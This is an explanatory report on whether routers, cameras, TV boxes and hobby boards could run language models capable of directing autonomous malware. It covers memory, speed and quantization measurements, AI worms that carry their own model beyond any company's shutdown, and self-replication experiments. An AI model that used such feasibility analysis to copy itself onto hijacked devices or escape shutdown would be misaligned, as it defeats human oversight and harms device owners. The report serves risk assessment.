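# Can low-power devices run AI models good enough for autonomous malicious agents?

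## The devices, the models and the question

An autonomous malicious agent is malicious software (malware) that uses an AI language model to decide what to do next, with no person directing it. Researchers have built such agents in laboratories, mostly on computers with a powerful graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does AI calculations quickly. Homes and offices have many cheaper devices that lack such a chip, such as routers, security cameras, TV boxes and small embedded boards. Criminals already hijack these low-power devices in bulk and run them as botnets, which are groups of machines controlled by one operator. It is much less clear whether the same devices could run a language model, and whether that model would be good enough to direct an attack.

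The answer matters because it affects who can switch the agent off. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, some of the most capable models are commonly estimated to have more than 5 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Models of that size have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch what they do and shut them down. A company can therefore cut off malware that uses its model by closing the account, but not malware that carries its own model. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype of such self-contained malware at the University of Toronto. Their paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, calls the AI companies' safety controls "structurally irrelevant" to it. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, write in *AI models may be capable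 of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that if a model spread across household gadgets, there would be "no centralized point to shut off".

A model would also let malware adapt to each machine it attacks. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human action. A conventional worm, such as WannaCry in 2017, exploits a fixed set of flaws, so patching those flaws stops it. The Toronto worm generated a new approach for each machine it reached, so no single patch would have been enough.

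### Models, tokens and agents

A language model is a program that continues text by calculating which token is likely to come next, adding that token to the text and repeating the calculation. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, often part of a word. Running a trained model is called inference. The calculation uses the model's parameters, and a model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, so an "8B" model has eight billion. In this report, a small language model is one with about 30 billion parameters or fewer.

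Training a model takes far more computing than running one, but an attacker can skip the training because several companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These models are often trained to refuse harmful requests. Guan and colleagues point out on their project page that an attacker with full control of the machine can get around those refusals.

Engineers can fit a model on a smaller machine by quantizing it, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. According to *Large Models for Small Devices*, a survey of AI on limited hardware by Das, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a 7B model takes up 28 GB at 32 bits per parameter, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Quantization makes the parameters less precise, and how much that hurts performance depends on the model and the task. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each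 token, which makes it faster, but the device must still store all of them.

A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model in a loop with software tools. A program carries out each request the model outputs, such as opening a file, and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. This program can be tiny. The model uses nearly all the memory and computing power, so the two don't have to run on the same machine.

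### The devices

The smallest devices are microcontrollers, single chips that run things like sensors and smart plugs. One example is Espressif's *ESP32-S3*, which product makers can also buy as a module with extra memory, the *ESP32-S3-WROOM-1 ESP32-S3-WROOM-1U*. ASUS's *RT-AX55* is an ordinary home router. Network cameras vary more, so the table includes two from the Swedish maker Axis, the P1465-LE and the more powerful Q1726. The TV box is Google's TV Streamer. The single-board computer, a bare circuit board that hobbyists and manufacturers build into other things, is the Raspberry Pi 5. The table also includes a laptop and a data-centre GPU for contrast.

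| Class | Example | Working memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | Espressif ESP32-S3 | 512 KB, plus up to 16 MB on the module | up to 16 MB |
| Home router | ASUS RT-AX55 | 256 MB | 128 MB |
| Network camera | Axis P1465-LE | 1 GB | 8 GB |
| Higher-end network camera | Axis Q1726 | 4 GB | 8 GB |
| TV box | Google TV Streamer (4K) | 4 GB | 32 GB |
| Single-board computer | Raspberry Pi 5 | 1 to 16 GB | memory card |
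| Laptop | common configuration | 16 GB | 512 GB |
| Data-centre GPU | Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | the server's disks |

Working memory grows more than 100,000-fold from the first row to the last. Even the GPU in the last row has far too little memory for the largest models, since 5 trillion parameters at 4 bits each would take up 2,500 GB, more than the memory of thirty such GPUs.

Routers are less suited to running AI models than their place in the table might suggest. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), which describes a home test, reports that a 1B model compressed to 4 bits came to a 768 MB file. That is three times the ASUS router's working memory and six times its storage. Some other routers have as little memory or less. A Huawei mesh router also has 256 MB, and the *Table of Hardware* from OpenWrt, a project that makes replacement router software, lists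 older routers with 32 or 64 MB, too little for the project's current releases.

TV boxes and the better single-board computers are the least powerful devices that could plausibly run a language model. The off-brand boxes that Anthropic bought for its own experiment cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory, as much as Google's box. Boards with more memory are expensive, and the 16 GB Pi 5 sells for $305. A hijacker doesn't pay for the hardware, but the price affects how many such boards there are to hijack.

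The devices' processors differ less than their memory. The ASUS router has four cores at 1.5 GHz, the Pi 5 has four at 2.4 GHz, and the microcontroller has two at 240 MHz. Both Axis cameras also have a deep-learning unit, advertised for recognising people and vehicles. It would speed up a language model only if someone had written software to run one on it. Das and colleagues describe a similar problem in image recognition. Researchers could run an 8-bit model on a microcontroller in real time but could only simulate the 4-bit version, because the low-level routines for it did not exist.

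All of these devices run on little electricity. The P1465-LE typically draws about 8 watts, where an H100 can draw up to 700.

### What makes a model useful

A model is useful to an agent on one of these devices only if it fits in memory, answers fast enough for the task, and is competent over many steps. Saxton's test is tiny (one board, one evening, six prompts), but it touches on all three requirements.

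The board was a 4 GB single-board computer that already ran the lights in Saxton's house. The 1B model fitted easily, with memory use peaking at about 1.3 GB. The 4B version of the same model did not fit, because it needed an estimated 3.6 GB and the board's regular work left only 3 GB free. A model on any hijacked device must also leave enough memory for the device's regular work, since the owner of a TV box, for example, will soon notice if it stops working.

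The 1B model processed about 37 tokens of input a second and generated about 13, which is faster than most people read and comfortable for a conversation. An agent has much more input to process, because the output of every tool goes back to the model as text. At 37 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens of new tool output take 54 seconds to process before the model can start its reply. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of calls to its model for each target, according to Guan and colleagues, and 300 calls of that length would take four and a half hours for input alone. Slowness is less of an obstacle to malware than to a product, though, since nobody is waiting for the reply. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its test network and still spread, although such delays give defenders more time to notice.

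Competence is the hardest of the three to judge. Saxton gave the model a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for any other. When asked to turn on a garage light, which was not on the list, it produced a call to do so. It also wrapped some answers in formatting that the instructions had forbidden, and scored six out of eight overall. Saxton thinks the 4B model would probably have handled the garage request correctly, but this is a guess because that model never ran.

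Errors of this sort compound. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a twenty-step task about 36% of the time and a fifty-step task about 8% of the time. Real agents can often notice a failure and try something else, so these figures are too low for a good agent, though they may be about right for a poor one. Guan and colleagues report that models that fit on a single GPU tend to retry things that have already failed, lose track of what they found earlier and write code with syntax errors. The Toronto group avoided many of these problems by building an elaborate program around the model that kept notes and supplied missing knowledge, so an agent's competence depends partly on the software around the model. But their model ran on a GPU, and the same support may not be enough for a model small enough to run on a TV box.

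Tests of separate skills can also overstate what a model can do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes tests of the component skills a model would need for replication, which means copying itself to another machine and starting to run there. The institute expressly does not claim that a model that passed every component test could replicate. Das and colleagues found that a compressed model of about 1B parameters scored 71% on a set of yes-or-no questions while giving the same answer to 97 out of 100. After correcting for the uneven mix of right answers, its score was 52.6%, where guessing gets 50%. Its answers were always in the proper format, so checking only that the model ran and gave valid answers would not have revealed the problem.

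### Where the model runs

Evidence about "AI malware" covers four quite different arrangements, and the demands on the device depend on which of them is meant.

If the agent uses a hosted commercial model, its program runs on the hijacked device and sends queries over the internet to an AI company. The device needs little more than a network connection, so even a router will do, and the agent can use a far better model than any small device could run. But the company can refuse requests, limit their rate or cut off the account.

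Local inference runs the model on the same device as the agent. Once the model is in place, no company is involved and the agent doesn't have to contact another machine to use it. However, all the limits in the table apply in full, and getting the model onto the device is also difficult. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could either carry the parameters in the malware or download them again from a public site at each new machine. The first option requires moving at least hundreds of megabytes, and the second depends on someone else's website.

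In offloaded inference, the agent on a weak device sends its queries to a model on another machine, which in the malicious case is also hijacked. Guan and colleagues used this design. When their worm took over a computer with a GPU, it set up a copy of the model there, which then served the agents on cameras and other devices that could not run one. The weak device's own memory hardly matters in this design, but the attacker must control at least one machine within reach that can run the model. Defenders who find that machine can cut off the devices that depend on it, although a worm with several such machines has no single point of failure.

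Distributed inference splits one model across several machines that compute each token together, so no single device needs to hold the whole model. Anthropic's researchers used this method to run a 26B model, slowly, on fifteen TV boxes. Communication between the devices delays every token, and all of the devices must stay switched on.

So a claim that a router can "run an AI agent" may be true of the agent and false of the model.

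A criminal could use a model as a tool to run malware, or a model could copy itself to other devices without anyone having asked it to. AI safety researchers have worried about the second case for years under the name of autonomous replication and adaptation. A criminal has some advantages, such as being able to pick a suitable model and prepare the software for a known device in advance, whereas a model acting alone would have to do all that itself. The hardware limits are the same in both cases, because a 4 GB device has room for the same number of parameters whoever or whatever installs them. In both the Toronto and Anthropic experiments, people gave the agents the goal of spreading, so the results are evidence of what a model could do with such devices, but hardly any evidence of whether one would start doing it unprompted.

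## Memory and speed: the arithmetic and the measurements on real boards

Whether a device can run a given model depends mainly on how much memory it has, and the model's speed mainly on how quickly the processor can read that memory. Anyone can estimate both from a specification sheet, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 show how far off the estimates are.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory for a model's parameters follows a simple rule:

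memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits, each parameter takes up half a byte, so a 1B model needs 0.5 GB, an 8B model 4 GB and a 26B model 13 GB. The table compares these sizes with the devices described earlier.

| Device | Memory | 1B (0.5 GB) | 8B (4 GB) | 26B (13 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller with extra memory | 16 MB | no | no | no |
| Home router | 256 MB | no | no | no |
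| Basic network camera | 1 GB | barely | no | no |
| Better camera or TV box | 4 GB | yes | no | no |
| Mid-range single-board computer | 8 GB | yes | yes | no |
| Top single-board computer or ordinary laptop | 16 GB | yes | yes | barely |
| Data-centre GPU | 80 GB | yes | yes | yes |

Real files are bigger than this because 4-bit formats store some parameters with more bits and add scaling factors, which the software needs to recover the original values. *Benchmarking Local Language Models for Social Robots using Edge Devices* (Lamouille, Zorec and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models for a teaching robot, including an 8B model that took up 4.9 GB and a 1B model that took up 0.8 GB. With the same overhead as the 8B model, a 26B model would take up about 16 GB, which is all the memory of the largest Raspberry Pi 5. A model of this size therefore has to be split across devices to run on cheap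 hardware, as Anthropic's researchers did with fifteen TV boxes.

The device's other software also needs memory, as Saxton found. *BitPrefill* (2026) reports that a 3B model at 16 bits, which takes 6 GB by the rule, ran out of memory on a board with 8 GB.

Even the router has room for a tiny model, but a model that small is unlikely to be much use to an agent. The router's 256 MB of memory would hold about 500 million parameters at 4 bits each if it stored nothing else, and the smallest models that researchers have tested on single-board computers have 135 million. In Lamouille and colleagues' test, a model with 270 million parameters scored 20% on a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 25%.

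A running model also keeps a cache of the tokens it has processed so far, so that it doesn't have to process them again for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The layers are the successive stages of the model's calculation. The key-value heads are the parts of each layer that store information about earlier tokens. Each head stores two lists of numbers per token, the keys and the values, which is where the 2 comes from.

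*LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen 2.5 1.5B as having 28 layers and 2 key-value heads, with 128 numbers per head. At 2 bytes per number, the key-value cache takes up about 29 KB per token. That comes to 59 MB at 2,048 tokens, the limit in the paper's tests, and 0.94 GB at 32,768 tokens, the model's maximum. The model itself is just under 1 GB at 4 bits, so a full cache roughly doubles the memory it needs. An agent tends towards the long end of this range because its tool output adds so many tokens.

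Removing parameters from a model can make its file larger and its replies slower. When Das and colleagues cut out parts of small language models, the remaining parameters no longer filled the fixed-size blocks of the 4-bit and 5-bit file formats, and the files grew by 21 to 49%. The cut-down models also wrote longer answers, and on a Raspberry Pi they took up to 3.4 times as long to reply.

A device could in principle keep a large model in storage and read it in piece by piece, but this would be extremely slow. A memory card that reads at 100 MB a second would take 40 seconds to supply the 4 GB that an 8B model needs for each token.

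### The limit on speed

Reading from working memory is much faster than reading from a card, but the same problem remains. To generate one token, the processor has to read all the parameters of an ordinary model, and it has to read them all again for the next token. This sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model* (Islam, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 GB a second for the Raspberry Pi 5 and 102 GB a second for the Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer from Nvidia with a small GPU. At 4 bits, the Pi can therefore generate at most 34 tokens a second with a 1B model and about 4 with an 8B model. The Jetson's limits are six times as high.

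The processor also has to read the cache for every token, which lowers the maximum speed. The effect is negligible for a short text, but with a full cache, the 1.5B model described above would have to read about twice as many bytes per token, which would cut its maximum speed by about half.

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RooflineBench*, show why memory and not calculation sets the limit. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. The time for the calculation and the time for the reading are therefore:

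calculation time = 2 × parameters ÷ operations per second

reading time = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

The speed depends on whichever takes longer, reading from memory or doing the arithmetic. With 16-bit weights, the processor does one operation for each byte it reads, and with 4-bit weights it does four. By Bi and colleagues' figures, a Raspberry Pi 5 could do about nine operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and a gaming GPU could do 38. So the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory.

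Data centres avoid much of this waste by answering many requests at once, so that each parameter the chip reads serves several streams of text (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). Kubwimana and Huang (2025), in *EdgeReasoning*, measured the gain on Nvidia's larger Jetson AGX Orin board. A 1.5B model took 73 minutes to work through a set of maths problems one at a time, but under 7 minutes when it worked on 30 at once. An agent with a device to itself usually produces a single stream of text, so it doesn't get this saving. A hijacked machine that serves many agents would, which is one reason offloaded inference is much more efficient than giving each device its own model.

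Mixture-of-experts models have a higher maximum speed than ordinary models of the same size, because the processor reads fewer bytes per token. On a Raspberry Pi 5, Lamouille and colleagues measured 6.4 tokens a second from Granite 4 Tiny, a mixture-of-experts model with 7B parameters, and 1.9 from Mistral, an ordinary 7B model. Granite was about as fast as an ordinary 1.7B model. Other features of Granite's design also reduce the work per token and may explain some of the difference.

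But the file sizes were almost the same, at 4.2 GB for Granite and 4.4 GB for Mistral, so neither would fit in a 4 GB TV box. Similarly, a 26B mixture-of-experts model that used 4B parameters per token could generate at most about 8 tokens a second at the Pi's bandwidth, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary 26B model, but both would need 13 GB of memory.

### What the boards achieved

Kubwimana and Huang ran models with 1.5B, 8B and 14B parameters at 16 bits per parameter on a board with a bandwidth of 204.8 GB a second. The formula gives minimum times of 15, 78 and 137 milliseconds per token. They measured about 24, 100 and 187 milliseconds, so the board reached between 60 and 80% of its theoretical maximum speed. When they reduced the parameters to 4 bits, answers came two to five times faster, with some loss of accuracy.

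The Raspberry Pi 5 does less well. If the formula is right, a model's speed times its file size should be about the same for every model on a board. In Lamouille and colleagues' results, that product is always between 7 and 9 GB a second, from their Qwen 3 models (14.2 tokens a second at 0.6B parameters, 3.2 at 4B) to their 8B model (1.9). This is about half of the Pi's official bandwidth, so halving the ceiling gives a fair estimate for this board. These are single runs, and the group counted chunks of output instead of exact tokens, but the pattern is too regular for that to matter much.

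Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *An Evaluation of LLMs Inference on Popular Single-board Computers*, found similar speeds. They ran 4-bit models of up to 7B parameters on three boards costing $55 to $130, and concluded that such boards can reliably run models of up to 1.5B. (One of the two researchers works for a company that sells local AI systems to small businesses.) They also found that, on the same Orange Pi board, one program for running models was up to four times as fast as another and drew 30 to 40% less power.

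Published speeds can differ widely even on the same hardware. Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing at the Edge*, and Tummalapalli and colleagues each added a Hailo-10H AI accelerator to a Raspberry Pi 5 and ran a 4-bit 1.5B Qwen model on it. Liao's group measured 22.3 tokens a second and Tummalapalli's measured 6.9. Both measurements may well be right, because the groups used different versions of the model and of the accelerator's software, and Tummalapalli's result is close to the manufacturer's figure of 6.82 for that version of the model.

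*Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) reports only 0.32 tokens a second for a 1.5B model on a Raspberry Pi 5 without an accelerator. Lamouille and colleagues ran the same model with the same software on the same type of board and got 9.2 tokens a second, nearly thirty times as fast. Something in Renney's set-up must have slowed the Pi down, so the paper's results from that board are best ignored.

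Islam and colleagues report 490 to 600 tokens a second for models of about 1B parameters on the Jetson Orin Nano's GPU, around three times what its memory bandwidth allows. Their tests were multiple-choice questions, so the figures presumably include the questions' tokens, which a model can process much faster than it can generate new ones.

The table gives the more useful results. The models are at 4 bits, except for Kubwimana and Huang's, which is at 16.

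| Study | Board | Model size | Tokens generated per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Raspberry Pi 4, 4 GB | 1B and above | mostly under 5 | 8 W peak |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Raspberry Pi 5, 8 GB | 3B | 2 to 5 | 10 W peak |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Orange Pi 5 Pro, 6 GB | 3B to 7B | 1.5 to 5 | 14 W peak |
| Lamouille and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 4, 8 GB | 1B / 8B | 3.9 / 0.6 | rough estimates only |
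| Lamouille and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5, 8 GB | 1B / 8B | 9.4 / 1.9 | rough estimates only |
| Liao and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5, 8 GB | 1.5B | 8.1 | 8.7 W |
| Liao and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 1.5B | 22.3 | 6.0 W |
| Tummalapalli and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 1.5B | 6.9 | 1.9 W (doubtful) |
| Renney and colleagues | M5Stack module, 4 GB | 1.5B | about 2.5 | 1.4 W |
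| Renney and colleagues | Jetson Orin Nano, 8 GB | 1.5B | about 9 | 12 to 13 W |
| Kubwimana and Huang | Jetson AGX Orin, 64 GB | 8B | about 10 | about 25 W |

The 1.9 W figure is doubtful because it is lower than the 3.5 W listed in the same paper for the idle board. The meter probably missed part of the system.

The accelerator results are weak evidence about hijacked devices in general, because the Hailo-10H is an add-on with its own 8 GB of memory, and an attacker can't count on finding one in a TV box. The M5Stack module is more interesting because it is only 54 mm square and 13 mm thick. A manufacturer could use it to put a slow 1.5B model into a household gadget for about $100, and it would use very little electricity.

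### Reading a long prompt

A model takes in many tokens of its prompt at once, so the processor can fetch a parameter from memory and use it for all of them. Each token still requires at least two operations per parameter, so with a long prompt the speed of calculation becomes the limit.

Reading a token is therefore much faster than writing one, at least on a board with a GPU. *BitPrefill* describes a 3B model running on a Jetson Orin Nano, with parameters of about 1.6 bits each. The model read a 512-token prompt in 277 milliseconds and then took 34 milliseconds to generate each token, so writing a token took about 60 times as long as reading one. Kubwimana and Huang's figures for the larger Jetson give a ratio of 70 to 80.

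Weaker processors gain less from this. Liao and colleagues' Raspberry Pi 5 read prompts of about 125 tokens in 0.8 seconds, or 156 tokens a second, and took about 19 times as long to write a token as to read one. In Saxton's home test, described earlier, the ratio was only about three. Agents read a lot, so the cheapest devices are at a particular disadvantage when running them.

Long prompts are also slower per token, because the model has to compare each token with the ones before it. According to the formula that Kubwimana and Huang fitted to their measurements, their 8B model would read 512 tokens in 0.4 seconds, but a prompt eight times as long (4,096 tokens) would take 12 seconds, nearly thirty times as long. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that the heavy calculation can also make small boards with GPUs lower their clock speed to stay within their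 power limits.

### How long a task would take

Suppose an agent has to generate 50,000 tokens to finish a task, for example in 250 steps of 200 tokens each. This takes 83 minutes at 10 tokens a second and 14 hours at 1 token a second. On a Raspberry Pi 5, the 1.5B model that Liao and colleagues tested would need about 1 hour and 43 minutes, and the 8B model that Lamouille and colleagues tested would need more than 7 hours. The 8B model would need 22 hours on a Raspberry Pi 4.

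Models that write out their reasoning before answering would use up those tokens quickly. Kubwimana and Huang compared two versions of an 8B model on a set of exam questions. The reasoning version averaged 811 tokens and 87 seconds per question, while the ordinary version took less than 7 seconds and was somewhat less accurate. At 811 tokens per decision, 50,000 tokens are enough for only about 60 decisions. Reasoning models may therefore be the least practical on a slow device, even though they would make the best agents for their size.

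Reading time comes on top of this, and it depends heavily on whether the device keeps its cache between steps. Suppose an agent receives 300 tokens of tool output at each of 100 steps. With the cache, the model reads only the new tokens, 30,000 in total, but without it the model rereads the whole history at every step, which adds up to about 1.5 million tokens. At the Raspberry Pi 5's 156 tokens a second, reading takes 3 minutes with the cache and 2 hours 40 minutes without it. At the 37 tokens a second in Saxton's test, it takes 14 minutes with the cache and 11 hours without it. These figures are too low for long histories because they ignore how reading slows down as the history grows.

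Keeping the cache uses memory instead. For the 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model, a 30,000-token cache would take up about 0.86 GB, which a 4 GB device can spare but a 1 GB camera cannot. An agent can also shorten its history by dropping or summarising old output, though it may then forget something it needs.

An attack is still possible with any of these times, unless it depends on reacting within seconds, for example to a defender working on the same machine.

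### Power, heat and the device's own work

Running a model uses little electricity by household standards. The Raspberry Pi 5 in Liao and colleagues' test drew about 4 W when idle and 8.7 W when generating text, and it used 1.16 joules per token. Generating the 50,000 tokens in the example would take 16 watt-hours, which is what a typical 8 W security camera uses in two hours and too little to notice on an electricity bill.

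*Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) used two devices with GPUs to test models that process images as well as text. It found that average power stayed about the same whatever the input, because either the memory or the calculating units were always fully busy. Energy use therefore depended mostly on how long the model ran, which in turn depended mostly on how much it wrote.

Heat is a bigger problem. Liao and colleagues ran an image-and-text model on the Raspberry Pi 5 for three half-hour sessions. The processor reached 83 to 85 °C, and after 14 to 17 minutes the board began to slow down. By the end it had lost about 24% of its speed, even though it had a fan and the room was only 20 °C. With the accelerator, the board stayed below 56 °C and did not slow down. Phones, which have no fan, also slow down. In Tummalapalli and colleagues' test, an iPhone 16 Pro fell from 40 tokens a second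 to 24 within twenty runs.

Many cameras and TV boxes have no fan either, and some sit in the sun or behind a television. They would probably slow down too, although a less powerful processor gives off less heat. Short tests may therefore overstate the speed a hijacked device could keep up for hours.

An owner might notice the model slowing the device's other work. Generating text kept the Raspberry Pi 5's processor about 98% busy. When Liao and colleagues ran a second demanding program at the same time, that program ran at 52% of its normal speed and the model at 55%. This test was deliberately extreme, and the slowdown would be smaller on a mostly idle device. But to stay hidden, malware would have to run the model more slowly or wait until nobody was using the device.

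### Devices that nobody tested

None of these papers includes a router, a security camera or a TV box. The researchers mostly used hobby boards with 4 to 16 GB of memory, along with the more powerful Jetsons and some phones and laptops. Renney and colleagues compare their work with five earlier studies, which used the same kinds of hardware. Das and colleagues' survey includes results from microcontrollers, but these are for image recognition networks far smaller than any useful language model.

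Tests on hobby boards overstate how well a camera or TV box would run a model. A Raspberry Pi 5 has a fairly modern processor and good software support, and its owner can give all of its memory to the model. A camera or TV box may have slower memory and an older processor, and the manufacturer's software already uses some of the memory and processing time. Islam and colleagues' results show how much the processor matters. The old Jetson Nano they tested has 50% more memory bandwidth than the Pi 5 but runs at 1.43 GHz instead of 2.4 GHz, and it was only about a third as fast with models of about 1B parameters. Their test probably consisted mostly of reading input, the task a slow processor delays most, but much of an agent's work is also reading.

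The older Raspberry Pi 4 is probably a better guide to what a 4 GB TV box could do. In Lamouille and colleagues' tests on that board, models with 1B to 2B parameters mostly generated 2 to 5 tokens a second. At that rate, the 50,000-token task would take roughly 3 to 7 hours, not counting the time the model needs to read its input.

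## What quantization costs a model in accuracy

Most of the model sizes given so far assume 4 bits per parameter. Developers usually publish models at 16 bits, so a 4-bit copy stores a quarter as much data. In most tests from 2025 and 2026, this reduction does surprisingly little harm to accuracy. Serious losses begin at 3 or 2 bits, unless the developer prepared the model for that precision.

### How quantization works

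Quantization replaces each parameter, which is a number such as 0.22, with a small whole number. At 8 bits there are 256 whole numbers to choose from, at 4 bits 16, and at 2 bits only four. Das and colleagues give the standard formula, which for b bits is:

q = clip(round(r ÷ S) + Z, 0, 2^b − 1)

Here r is the original parameter and q is the whole number that goes into the file. The scale S is the gap between neighbouring values that the format can represent, and the zero point Z is the whole number that stands for 0. Clipping moves any result outside the permitted range to the nearest end of it. When the model runs, the software recovers an approximate parameter:

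r′ = S × (q − Z)

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sets the scale by spreading the available values evenly between the smallest and largest parameters. For example, if five parameters run from −0.30 to 0.60, their range is 0.90. At 4 bits, the scale S is 0.90 ÷ 15 = 0.06 and the offset Z is 0.30 ÷ 0.06 = 5. Dividing the parameter 0.22 by S gives 3.67, which rounds to 4, and adding Z gives 9. The software later converts this back to 0.06 × (9 − 5) = 0.24, an error of 0.02.

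| Original | 8 bits (S = 0.0035, Z = 85) | 4 bits (S = 0.06, Z = 5) | 2 bits (S = 0.30, Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.300 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| −0.08 | −0.081 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.219 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average error | 0.0006 | 0.010 | 0.042 |

At 2 bits, −0.08 and 0.05 have become the same number.

One extreme value can make all the others less precise. If the last parameter were 6.00, the gap at 4 bits would grow to 0.42, which is larger than any of the other four parameters. Software therefore divides the parameters into small groups, often of 128, and gives each group its own scale. It can also choose a narrower range and clip values outside it.

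Most people quantize a model after training. The alternative is to simulate the rounding during training, so that the model learns parameters that still work when rounded. This usually gives better results at very low precision, but it takes far more computation.

The methods GPTQ (2022) and AWQ (2023) made 4-bit quantization normal for trained models. GPTQ uses a small sample of text to adjust parameters so that their errors partly cancel, and AWQ protects the parameters that affect the output most. Researchers still use both, mainly on GPUs. The usual choice on small boards is now the GGUF file format, and Renney and colleagues describe its Q4_K_M variant as the practical standard.

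Quantized model files can use more bits per parameter than their labels state. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the description of a heavily compressed model, lists a "4-bit" GGUF version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B that averages 5.2 bits per parameter and a "2-bit" version that averages 2.8.

### Where the losses begin

Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models of four sizes on mathematics, science and programming. The table shows the average score over five tests, using GPTQ or AWQ, whichever scored higher.

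| Model size | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.7 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| 7B | 63.3 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| 14B | 71.9 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 32B | 74.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 |

At 4 bits, the models lost at most 1.6 points, with no clear relationship between size and loss. At 3 bits, small models lost more. The 1.5B model lost more than a fifth of its score, while the two largest lost about 3 points each.

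The losses also depend on the task and on how the model was trained. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell up to four times as much on competition mathematics as on primary-school arithmetic. At 3 bits, a 32B model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) lost 15 points on the competition problems, while one trained on another model's answers lost 10. This is only one pair of models, but many current reasoning models use reinforcement learning.

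Developers can also quantize the cache of earlier tokens, but the results vary widely. With one method, a 4-bit cache lowered the 1.5B model's score by only 1.3 points. Another method cut its average score from 48.7 to 2.5, because a few extreme values in that model distorted the scaling. Developers therefore have to check the result for each model.

Quantization seems to harm tool use no more than it harms mathematics. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) tested three Polish-language models on 67 tasks, most of which involved looking up weather data with tools. The largest, an 11B model, passed 54 tasks at 8 bits, 48 at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits. From 3 bits to 2, the number of tasks passed fell from 31 to 10 for the 7B model and from 15 to 1 for the 8B model.

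Prejzner's models did better at 3 bits than Liu and colleagues' smaller models. Prejzner's tasks were probably easier, and a "3-bit" GGUF file averages more than 3 bits. The point at which accuracy collapses also depends on the scoring. In an earlier version of Prejzner's test, the collapse seemed to start between 4 and 3 bits, until Prejzner corrected questions that had penalised harmless rounding.

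*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that could run their programs and revise them up to five times. It found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits in any of four models, but the test was so hard that this is only weak evidence that quantization does little harm. The best model, with 32B parameters, solved 13.9% of the problems at 16 bits and about 11% at 4 bits, a loss of about a fifth if the difference is real. This was the largest drop of the four, so the test doesn't support the idea that bigger models lose less accuracy when quantized.

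General-knowledge questions are a poor way to detect the accuracy a model loses to quantization. PrismML reports that quantizing Qwen3.6-27B to 2.8 bits lowered its score from 93.4 to 88.9 on a broad multiple-choice exam and from 93.3 to 57.5 on a mathematics competition.

### Models with about 1.58 bits per parameter

Some developers restrict every parameter to −1, 0 or +1, multiplied by a shared scale. Such models are called ternary. A choice between three values carries about 1.58 bits of information (log₂ 3), but the files are somewhat larger in practice. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) explains that packing five parameters into each byte takes about 1.63 bits per parameter, and that many programs use 2 bits instead. The scales take additional space.

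The best-known example is Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which has 2 billion parameters and was trained with ternary weights from the start. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang et al., 2025) compares it with five ordinary 16-bit models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. BitNet averaged 54.2 over 16 tests, just behind the best of the five, Qwen2.5 1.5B, at 55.2. The other four scored between 42 and 49.

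A 4-bit Qwen2.5 1.5B is the fairer comparison for BitNet on a small device. BitNet averaged 55.0 across three tests, while the better of two 4-bit Qwen versions averaged 52.2. BitNet scored higher on arithmetic problems and following instructions, but lower on general knowledge.

BitNet's memory saving over the 4-bit Qwen is smaller than the published figures suggest. Ma and colleagues give 0.4 GB for BitNet and 0.7 GB for Qwen, a saving of about two-fifths, but these figures leave out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each possible token. *Research and analysis of performance of LLM on the Raspberry Pi 5*, from the developers of the open-source intrusion detection system Stratosphere Linux IPS, reports that BitNet used 1.5 GB of memory on a Pi 5 and Qwen 1.85 GB, a saving of about a fifth. BitNet's file was the larger of the two. The comparison is rough because the two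 models were run with different software.

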